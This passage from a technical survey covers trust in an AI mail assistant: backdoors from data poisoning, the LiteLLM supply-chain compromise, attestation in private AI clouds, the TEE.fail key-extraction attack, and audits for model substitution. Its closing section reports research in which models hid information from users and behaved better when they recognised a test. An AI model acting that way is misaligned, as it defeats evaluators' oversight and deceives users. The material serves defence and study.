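The preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who only poisons data cannot make a model learn a trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn. If the model can learn the rule for recognising the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same training. The result does not cover a supplier who sets weights or random numbers directly. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which a company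 with no reason for suspicion would lack.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum. The paper proves similar results for models whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, but nobody knows how to split a request to summarise an email into random pieces like this.

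The company using the mail assistant can only query the provider's model, so it is in the weaker tester's position. The provider would remain in the TCB for truthful summaries no matter how many tests the model passed. The provider could also serve a different model from the one the company tested.

### What signatures and build records prove

Model signing applies a digital signature to a model's files. A provenance record is a signed statement of how someone made a file, including the source code, the build system and, for a model, the training data. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file.

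| Evidence | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed exactly this file | Whether the file is safe, and whether a thief has the key |
| Provenance record | The signer claims that this source, data and process produced the file | Whether the claim is true, and whether the source and data are harmless |
| Reproducible build | This source and these tools produce exactly this file | Whether the source is safe, and whether the tools contain a backdoor like Thompson's |

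A signature is still useful because it reveals whether a download site or network has altered the file. Users then have to trust whoever controls the signing key instead of everyone who handles the file. Attestation, by contrast, shows which software a machine is running.

Reproducing a model is harder than reproducing a program because the chips that train large models may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training. Even an exact reproduction would not expose the backdoor in random Fourier features if the supplier chose the random numbers, because the customer would reproduce the backdoor too. A provenance record for a model should therefore include the source of the random numbers.

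### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that connects programs to models from many providers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* reported 95 million downloads in a month. If the company's gateway used LiteLLM, the package would be in the TCB for all three of the mail assistant's security properties, because it would run inside the gateway with access to the gateway's passwords.

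On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026), a notice sent to a security mailing list that day, linked the attack to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports that the malicious versions stole cloud credentials and other keys. The figure in the title of the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) comes from a summary marked as AI-generated.

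Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* gives a timeline of the attack. The attackers used a stolen PyPI access token to publish the first malicious version at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. At 11:48, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until their system crashed. Within an hour, the attackers were flooding the public discussion with spam and using maintainers' accounts to close it.

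VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that the malicious code was in the packages on PyPI but not in the project's source on GitHub, so reading the source would not have revealed it, as with Thompson's compiler. A signature would not have helped either if the attackers had also stolen the signing key. A reproducible build would have revealed the difference if someone had rebuilt the package from source and compared it with the PyPI version before installing it. Requiring a provenance record from the project's own build system would have blocked a package uploaded directly with a stolen token, unless the attackers also controlled that system.

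The company can reduce its exposure without waiting for LiteLLM's developers. It can accept only the exact package files its engineers have approved, and test new versions on a machine that holds no real credentials. It can also wait before installing an update. A one-day delay would have been enough here, since FutureSearch discovered the attack after 69 minutes. But the discovery depended on a bug in the malware, and a version that stole the same keys without crashing anything might have gone unnoticed for much longer than a day.

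## Running models on hardware someone else controls

The mail assistant's provider is in the TCB for the secrecy of documents even if the connection is encrypted, because that encryption protects documents only until they reach the provider's machines. If the provider rents those machines from a cloud host, the host's staff may also be able to copy the contents of the machines' memory, so the host is in the TCB too. A contract that forbids both firms from keeping the data does not remove either from the TCB.

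Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of its servers for AI requests, explains why a provider's privacy promises are hard to check. Outsiders usually cannot verify a promise not to log prompts, and a software update could start logging them by accident. Administrators also have far-reaching access for emergencies, so an engineer who backs up a failing server during an outage may also copy customers' data.

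### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data from the machine's operator. AI services mostly use the kind that protects an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. A hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of every virtual machine it runs, but the processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives.

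Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains how this works with SEV-SNP, the version built into AMD's server chips. A small security processor inside the chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine. The chip also checks every memory access against a table it controls, so the hypervisor cannot substitute an old page of memory or swap one page for another. The hypervisor is therefore outside the TCB for secrecy, as long as the chip works, but inside it for availability, because it can still shut the virtual machine down.

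AMD excludes some attacks, mainly side-channel attacks, from what SEV-SNP protects against. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers a secret from indirect signs, such as which parts of a shared cache a program has used. Software inside the virtual machine has to avoid producing such signs.

### Attestation step by step

A customer also needs to know that the machine at the other end is a confidential virtual machine running the expected software. Attestation provides evidence of this. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints of files that change if anyone alters the file. In Meta's system it works as follows:

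1. **Measured start-up.** The security processor hashes the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, the kernel's settings and a small start-up program. The result is the launch digest. The start-up program contains the hash of the rest of the operating system and checks it before loading it, so the launch digest indirectly covers that too. The operating system then checks the application.
2. **Hardware key.** Each chip contains a unique secret. The security processor combines it with the version numbers of the chip's firmware to produce a signing key. Older firmware results in a different key, so a host cannot quietly go back to a version with known flaws.
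3. **New connection.** The user's phone sends a nonce, a random number for one use only. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one and prepares to send the public one, PK.
4. **Signed report.** The security processor signs a report with the chip's key:

   report = Sign(launch digest, firmware versions, hash(PK), hash(evidence)).

The evidence includes the nonce and proof that the software appears in a public log. The phone follows the chain of signatures back to AMD's root key, which is built into the app, and checks the nonce, the firmware versions and the log entries. If everything matches, the phone and the virtual machine use PK to set up an encrypted connection, and the phone sends its data.

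The nonce prevents the host from reusing a report made before it changed the software. Without the hash of PK, the host could forward a genuine report from a protected machine but substitute its own public key, and then read everything the phone sent.

The phone also has to reject software that Meta has withdrawn. Meta publishes a signed list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each signature expires after 24 hours. A host that holds back new lists could therefore keep a withdrawn version in use for at most about a day.

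### Adding a GPU

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory, outside the main processor's protection. Meta uses NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, which have a similar protected mode. When the confidential virtual machine starts, it requests a signed report from the GPU and checks it against NVIDIA's reference values. If they don't match, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, it sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, so the host handles only encrypted data between the two chips.

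The phone checks only the virtual machine's software and relies on that software to have checked the GPU. If an attacker can forge the virtual machine's report, the phone cannot rely on the GPU's protection.

Two parts of the GPU system remain unencrypted: the GPU's own memory and NVLink, the connection between GPUs. The memory is hard to reach because it is in the same package as the processor. Models too large for one GPU need NVLink, which Meta considers difficult to tap because it is very fast and nobody sells suitable equipment. Its speed and the lack of equipment make an attack expensive now, but the cost of such equipment can fall quickly.

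### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When an AI request is too demanding for an Apple phone or computer, the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute. Its original servers, or "nodes", use Apple's own chips and a reduced version of the iPhone's operating system. Apple left out the tools that administrators normally use, including remote command lines and general-purpose logs. Only a fixed set of measurements can leave a node. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, generates new disk encryption keys at every restart and does not keep the old ones, so data left on the disk becomes unreadable.

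In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a device encrypts each request to the keys of a few nodes, and accepts a node only if its attested software appears in a public transparency log. Apple can add entries to this append-only log, but outsiders can detect if it removes one. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can then compare the image with the log entry. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that they can also run the image on a Mac with demonstration models.

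The log discourages Apple from running malicious software but does not prevent it. Devices accept any image that Apple has approved and logged, and outsiders may have to wait 90 days before they can examine the image. By then it could have leaked a great deal of data, although the evidence would remain in the log.

Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might physically break into a few nodes. To keep such an attacker from targeting a particular person, a relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is legitimate without identifying the user. The design protects a chosen target better than it protects users in general. If there are 1,000 nodes and any of 10 can decrypt a given request, an attacker who controls one node can decrypt at most about 1% of requests and cannot choose whose. But if a person sends 100 requests, there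 is about a 63% chance that this node could decrypt at least one of them.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of the design, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple also makes the chips and writes the software that checks the attestations on the user's device. If Apple as a whole were dishonest, it could certify a key that belonged to an unprotected machine. A few employees would find this difficult to do in secret, because several Apple teams check each node before certification, with an outside observer. The design therefore protects users much more from Apple's administrators, and from intruders who steal those administrators' passwords, than from Apple itself.

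In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software. Using other companies' hardware partly answers the objection from Trail of Bits, since Apple does not own Intel's or NVIDIA's keys, but it adds new companies to the TCB.

Apple counts everything from the firmware to the host's operating system as part of the TCB, because it does not assume that a confidential virtual machine will keep the host out. It intends to publish all the binaries and keeps a public ledger of the hardware in use. For components that could leak user data, attestation has to depend on at least two independent vendors. If these are Intel and Google, someone who steals an Intel key still has to defeat Google's Titan. Titan offers less protection against Google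 itself, which makes it and physically controls the machines. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the earliest requests did not have all of them.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a chain of servers that runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The phone uses attestation to check the first server, which runs in an AMD confidential virtual machine. The servers behind it receive credentials only if their software matches Google's internal reference values. The TPUs had no standard trusted execution environment, so Google built a "hardened" platform around them, without remote command lines, and describes its protection as comparable.

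The phone therefore verifies the first server and relies on Google's key service for the rest. In 2025 Google published hashes of the server software, which would let an outsider confirm that a file matched Google's version but not learn what the software did. Outside review came mainly from the security company NCC Group (2025), which spent 100 person-days on the system. The review's scope excluded the AMD platform. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC found that the timing of traffic through the relay that hides users' addresses could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many other users makes the timing hard to interpret.

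Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and that devices will be able to verify the software before sending data. Google also plans to store users' information between sessions. Only the user's devices will hold the keys to this memory, but the server will have to decrypt the memory temporarily to use it. A compromised server could then read stored information as well as the current request.

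Google is also preparing a version for businesses that want to run their own models. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* describes the TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026. AMD's protected environment checks each TPU's identity and configuration before giving it access to protected memory, much as in Meta's arrangement with NVIDIA GPUs. Google has not yet published important security details.

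### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, which would normally rule out AI features on Meta's servers. Meta offers summaries and writing suggestions anyway through a system called Private Processing. Like Apple, Meta uses an outside relay and anonymous credentials to prevent anyone from steering a particular user's requests to a particular machine.

Cloudflare keeps Meta's transparency log, so Meta cannot secretly add software to it. The log is a simple signed list, not a Merkle tree, in which one short hash covers every entry. With a Merkle tree, anyone who has saved an old hash can check that nobody has rewritten the earlier entries. Without this check, Meta's users have to rely more on Cloudflare's honesty and on outsiders who regularly save copies of the list.

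Meta gives researchers access to the code but keeps the model weights and system prompts private. The log contains hashes of both, which show when Meta changes them but not what they do.

| What users still have to trust | Apple's own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip makers | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | AMD, Google | AMD, NVIDIA |
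| Firmware | Apple's, open to inspection | Several makers', which Apple counts in the TCB | AMD's and Google's | AMD's and NVIDIA's |
| Published software | Every production image, within 90 days | All binaries, according to Apple's plan | A public record of server software | Code, but not weights or system prompts |
| Key management | Apple certifies each node | At least two vendors for sensitive components | Google's internal key service | AMD certifies each chip |
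| Physical custody | Apple | Google | Google | Meta |

If the mail assistant's provider offered a similar service, the company's gateway could check the attestation before sending any documents. The TCB for secrecy would then no longer include the provider's administrators or the host's software, but it would still include the chip makers and the inference server. Because the company writes its own gateway, it would also have an advantage over WhatsApp users, who depend on Meta's app to check Meta's servers.

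### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from trusted execution environments on Intel and AMD servers. The attacker places a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record the data passing between them (SecurityWeek). The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also take over the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes about three minutes. A cloud host already has this access, which would be hard for an outsider to get.

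The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. If E is the encryption and k the key, then

c = E(k, address, data),

so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value c. The attacker cannot decrypt c directly but can see when a value repeats. By watching these repetitions while the processor uses a secret key, the researchers could work out the key.

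The extracted keys included attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report that falsely describes an ordinary computer as running approved software in a protected environment. The client's checks of the signature, firmware version and nonce all succeed because the key is genuine and the report is new. The client then encrypts its data to a public key that the attacker chose. The researchers also used stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads without any protection.

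If a client accepts reports from any genuine chip, the attacker doesn't need access to the provider's data centre. They could use a key from a second-hand server, although they would still have to redirect the client's traffic. Apple's hardware ledger and Meta's log of authorised machines can block this attack by limiting which chips a client accepts, but they don't help if the attacker takes the key from an authorised machine.

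Two similar attacks from the month before, Battering RAM and WireTap, had worked only on processors with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the newest servers use. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. They say physical attacks of this kind are outside what their products protect against. That may be reasonable for a chip maker, but it leaves a gap in protection for customers who bought confidential computing because they did not trust whoever had the machines.

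Meta has not fully accounted for the TEE.fail attack. A year later, its white paper still treats defeating attestation as out of scope, on the grounds that it would require collusion with the hardware vendors. It also lists memory encryption as a defence against physical inspection. TEE.fail needed no collusion, and it extracted keys despite the encryption. Meta's other defences, data-centre security and anonymous routing, make an attack by an outsider or a single employee much harder. But Meta as a whole controls the data centres, and anonymous routing would hide only the sender's identity, which the messages themselves might reveal.

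Apple's original threat model includes an attacker who can defeat some of the hardware's protections. TEE.fail demonstrates an attack on Intel and AMD servers, not on Apple's chips, but Apple's expansion to Google Cloud relies partly on Intel chips.

Other attacks on these environments need no special equipment. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp (2023), the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD's chips check updates to their microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions, which let an attacker load a malicious update. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, and clients can then refuse older versions. The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to fix because it lies in how the chip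 encrypts its memory.

### Performance costs

Encryption adds delay mainly when data moves between the CPU and the GPU. Most of a language model's computation happens inside the GPU, so this delay can be small compared with the time needed to produce an answer. According to TechRadar, Google says the TPU 8tx has a "near-zero" performance penalty, but that is not an independent measurement.

Deleting data after each request also adds computation. Servers usually speed up long conversations by keeping intermediate results from earlier turns. Meta turns off this storage between requests, and the phone sends the whole conversation again each time. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model processes 27,500 input tokens over ten turns, compared with 5,000 if the server had kept its earlier results. This extra work comes from the promise to retain nothing, so faster encryption would not reduce it.

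### What attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies the software on a machine, but that software may have flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes one in Private Cloud Compute. The program that prepares a node at start-up unpacked archives without checking where their files would go. An attacker who could supply the node's configuration could therefore write files anywhere with full administrator rights. In Apple's research environment, a Sentry researcher used this flaw to send a node's operating data, including data about its AI requests, to his own server. A function that should have checked part of the configuration was empty in the published source code.

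A node with this flaw would have passed attestation, because it would have been running exactly the software that Apple had approved. An outside researcher was able to find the flaw because Apple had published the software itself rather than only its hashes, and Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

The same limit applies to the model. An attested hash of the weights can assure the company that the provider is running the model the company tested. Without the hash, the company would have to infer this from the model's answers or trust the provider. But the hash doesn't show whether the model has a hidden backdoor, and a trusted execution environment will run a backdoored model exactly as supplied.

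A model that outsiders cannot inspect can weaken secrecy from the operator. If a WhatsApp user's question needs current information, a model inside Private Processing writes a web search. The search leaves the protected environment in readable form and passes through Meta's servers to a search engine. The model can make up to five searches per question, each with up to 100 characters, so up to 500 characters of a private conversation could leave this way. Nobody outside Meta can inspect the weights or system prompt that determine what the model puts in a search. Meta instructs the model to include only what is necessary, shows users each search, and lets them turn the feature off. While the feature is on, the model is part of the TCB for keeping messages secret from Meta.

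## Who can observe a model's behaviour and who can misreport it

If the provider offers attestation, the company can use it to check which model the provider is running. Otherwise the company depends on reports, such as the provider's name for the model, an evaluator's account of its safety, or a tool's message that it has sent an email. Each source of these reports observes only part of what happens and could misreport that part.

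The table below includes a reseller, a firm that passes customers' requests on to a model provider. Vendors often call this kind of service a gateway, but it is separate from the company's own gateway.

| Party | What it sees | What it could alter or misstate | What check exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application developer (here, the company's engineers) | Prompts, tool calls and final answers | The system prompt, the logs, the choice of model | Logs that the developer cannot edit, the provider's usage records |
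| Reseller | Every request and answer in readable form | The model's name, the text in either direction, the amount used | Statistical tests, buying from the provider directly |
| Model provider | The whole context, the weights, any hidden reasoning | The model version, its precision, hidden instructions, the length of the context | Statistical tests, recomputation, proofs of inference, attestation |
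| Tool server | The details of each call, the data it holds | The results, the description of what a tool does | The records of the system behind the tool |
| Outside evaluator | The versions, settings and logs that the developer provides | Its methods and results, and what it leaves out | A second evaluator, published methods, disclosure of funding |
| The model | Its context | Which model it is, what it did and why | Logs kept by software outside the model |

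Most of these checks compare one party's report with a record that someone else keeps. For example, if the assistant claims to have sent a message, the company can check the mail server's log. Checking the provider is harder because nobody else has a record of what ran on its machines.

### What a provider can change

A provider can save money by serving something other than the advertised model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as using a smaller model at busy times, skipping layers, cutting the context short, reducing the model's reasoning and reusing an answer to a similar request. Another is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter.

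For the mail assistant, such changes could affect security as well as quality. The company may have chosen a model for its resistance to prompt injection, and a substitute may be much less resistant. A shortened context could leave the end of a contract out of a summary.

Changes can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Providers therefore have their own reasons to want a reliable check.

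Asking a model what it is does not work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models could name their family and developer, but correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A provider can also give the model a hidden instruction to claim another identity. When the researchers told three other companies' models that they were Meta's Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

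### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting model substitution as a standard statistical problem. An auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have the same source. Models choose words partly at random, so even identical copies give different answers, and the test has to compare whole sets.

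For two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same character. If this count is k, it then calculates

D = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the service's set) − 2 × (average k between the sets).

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two of the service's answers at 14, and one answer from each set at 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random sets and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference.

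In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, and it flagged 11 of them. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

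A flag does not reveal the cause, which could be quantisation, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting. Auditors can also have an interest in the result. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose services all passed. He and his colleagues disclosed this and published their code and data so that others can repeat the work.

The test is also fairly easy to evade. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when a provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantised model. Because the test sends each prompt several times, a provider could also recognise it and use the real model whenever it suspects an audit.

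### Later tests and audits

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an audit that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, which makes it look more like ordinary traffic. The auditor typically generates 100 more answers with a trusted copy of the model the service claims to run, then ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the service does run that model, every rank is equally likely. Otherwise, high or low ranks tend to appear too often.

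Honest services can fail such tests because they use different settings, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. It scores how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

z = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Different settings tend to shift all the answers' scores together, whereas occasional substitution gives only a few answers unusually high scores. The method therefore adjusts the assumed temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the service if it finds more than an honest service would normally produce.

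On 26 services that appeared honest, *API-TAIL* raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting, with 200 requests, a provider that replaced 10% of answers. In TokenRhythm's comparison, the two earlier tests detected none of this substitution after being adjusted to tolerate the same range of honest settings. The company made those adjustments itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

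In one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer, the test never detected it at a 10% substitution rate and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. This is a serious limitation because an older version could still contain a weakness that the newer one fixed.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where the models come from. They found 17 such resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and tested 24 model offerings from three of them. A fingerprinting program, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, matched 11 of the 24 (46%) to a model other than the one claimed. In a controlled test, the program wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time, which would mean fewer than one false flag among 24 honest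 offerings on average.

Some of these mismatches look like cheating to save money. For example, one model sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the one claimed, including one sold as GPT-5-mini that matched GPT-5. Cost-cutting does not explain those cases, so some may be errors by the program or mistakes by the resellers.

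A correct match does not guarantee normal performance either. The program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model scored about 37% on a medical exam there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. The resellers may have changed something other than the model, such as how long it could reason.

A model substitution can also go undetected. The substitute Qwen model scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% on a mathematics contest, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%. A company that tested its provider only on the science questions would probably not notice the substitution.

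Auditors also have to consider how hard a provider will try to avoid detection. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes three levels: a provider may substitute another model without looking at requests, send known audit prompts to the genuine model, or imitate the genuine model's answers to any suitable prompt. The company could make its audits harder to recognise by using prompts that resemble its employees' ordinary requests.

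If only the provider has the model's weights, a company using the service has no independent copy to compare it with. The company can save the service's answers and compare them with later ones, which may show that the model has changed but cannot show that it was the advertised model to begin with.

### Recomputing an answer

An auditor who has the weights can check an answer more precisely by recomputing it. To choose each token, a common method takes the model's score ℓᵢ for every possible token i and picks the one with the highest value of

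ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where T is the temperature and gᵢ is random noise. A number called the seed determines all the noise. Given the weights, the settings and the seed, the auditor can work out which token the provider should have picked.

Exact agreement is too strict a standard, because different chips and workloads add numbers in a different order. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, the same prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs with random sampling switched off. Their method therefore measures how far the provider's token t fell short of the auditor's choice t̂:

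δ = (ℓ_t̂ + T·g_t̂) − (ℓ_t + T·g_t).

δ is zero when the two tokens match, as they did over 98% of the time in honest runs. Numerical noise usually causes small differences, while a wrong model causes larger or more frequent ones. The method distinguished a 4-bit quantised model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Checking an answer is also faster than generating it, often by three to five times, because the auditor already has the text and can process it all at once.

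A successful check shows that the specified model would have produced this text with this seed, within the range of normal noise. A provider could pass by running the real model only on answers it expects the auditor to check, so the auditor should choose which answers to check at random, after receiving them. The parties should also fix the seed in advance, or the provider could search for one that makes a false answer look right. Very small changes may still pass. For one of the three models tested, the researchers' standard measure could not reliably detect a small change in temperature when the auditor and provider used different hardware.

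The provider can instead send activation fingerprints, which are compressed records of the model's internal values as it processed each token. These can reveal 4-bit quantisation after as few as two tokens. However, they show only that the real model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, then run the real model over it to get valid fingerprints.

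Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves the provider nothing, because it still has to run the real model. But by their figures, processing finished text can cost a third to a fifth as much as generating it. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the real one, the fraud would cost 30% to 43% as much as honest service. Fingerprints therefore reduce the incentive to cheat, but they don't remove it unless the auditor also checks how the provider chose each token.

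### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider that wants to keep its weights secret can use a zero-knowledge proof. It first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds without having to trust a chip maker.

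Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum. Many proofs use a method called sumcheck to verify these sums without repeating them. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the prover uses it to reduce the claim to a claim about a sum with half as many terms. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A prover that starts with a false total must keep its later answers consistent with numbers it could not predict, so it almost certainly fails.

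Producing the proof takes most of the computation. The prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips are not built for. The measurements below come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. Those for the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026).

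| Model | What the proof covers | Speed or time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | A whole generated text | 86 tokens per minute | Xia and colleagues |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| A 13-billion-parameter model | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
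| Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of the model's 163 parts | 1,259 seconds | Lim and Yong |

At 86 tokens per minute, proving a 300-token email from the small Gemma model would take about three and a half minutes. Progress may be much faster than the table suggests. One vendor claims to prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single GPU, but Xia and colleagues note that the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed. If the claim is correct, proofs could be practical for a mail assistant built on a medium-sized open model.

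Lim and Yong reduce the work by having the provider prove only a sample of the model's parts. The provider commits to the values that pass between the parts, and then has to prove the two end parts and a few others chosen at random. In their 70-billion-parameter test, the sample contained three of the 161 other parts, so it had about a 1.9% chance of including a single false part. Reaching a 95% chance of catching that part would take 160 independent audits. This could deter a provider that cheats every day to save money, but it offers little protection against one falsified summary.

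There are several ways for a dishonest provider to pass:

- It can commit to the wrong weights at the start. The commitment identifies a set of numbers, and someone still has to confirm that they belong to the advertised model.
- It can choose weights that make much of the computation trivial. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a valid proof does not establish that the provider did as much work as the model's public design implies.
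- If the provider's own commitments determine the random sample, it can keep changing them until the sample misses the false part. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on a small model. A random number that the auditor supplies after the provider has committed prevents this.
- It can answer customers with one model and prove another. Many proofs cover a version of the model converted to simpler arithmetic. In Lim and Yong's tests, this version predicted the same next token as the original about 85% of the time.

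*FlashProve-Next* proposes to close the last gap by proving what runs in production, including hidden prompts and the choice of tokens. Its scheme accepts an answer if the share of computation outside normal tolerance and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule stay below public limits. Those limits have to be strict because a provider could cheat on whatever share they allow.

### Evaluations that the developer controls

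Customers often rely on evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to use, since proof that a provider runs a particular model does not show this. The developer may choose the evaluation conditions, including the model version, the system prompt, the safeguards, the amount of reasoning and the logs that an evaluator receives. A truthful report on one set-up can therefore mislead customers who use another.

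In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. This was a sensible way to study the models' own tendencies, and both companies disclosed it. But the tests did not measure the products as customers used them, and both companies had released newer models by the time the results came out.

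A developer could also give the evaluator a model that behaves more carefully than the one it sells. The evaluator can check for this by buying ordinary access under another name, repeating some of the tests and comparing the answers statistically. An evaluator with access to the weights can also record their hash, which a customer could later compare with the attested hash of the model they are using.

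Even an honest evaluation may not predict a model's behaviour in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results are informative about behaviour outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that testing a whole system, or several agents together, introduces many more sources of variation than testing a model alone.

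### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They measured how often models took covert actions, such as deliberately hiding relevant information from the user. After OpenAI trained its o3 model against this behaviour, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests.

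However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. In experiments that changed this belief, models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models getting better at recognising tests. They could study this effect because the models wrote down their suspicions, but a model's written reasoning may not accurately record how it reached a decision.

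Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of cases where it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. An evaluator would then measure a rate of

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%,

or less than a quarter of the real one. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong.

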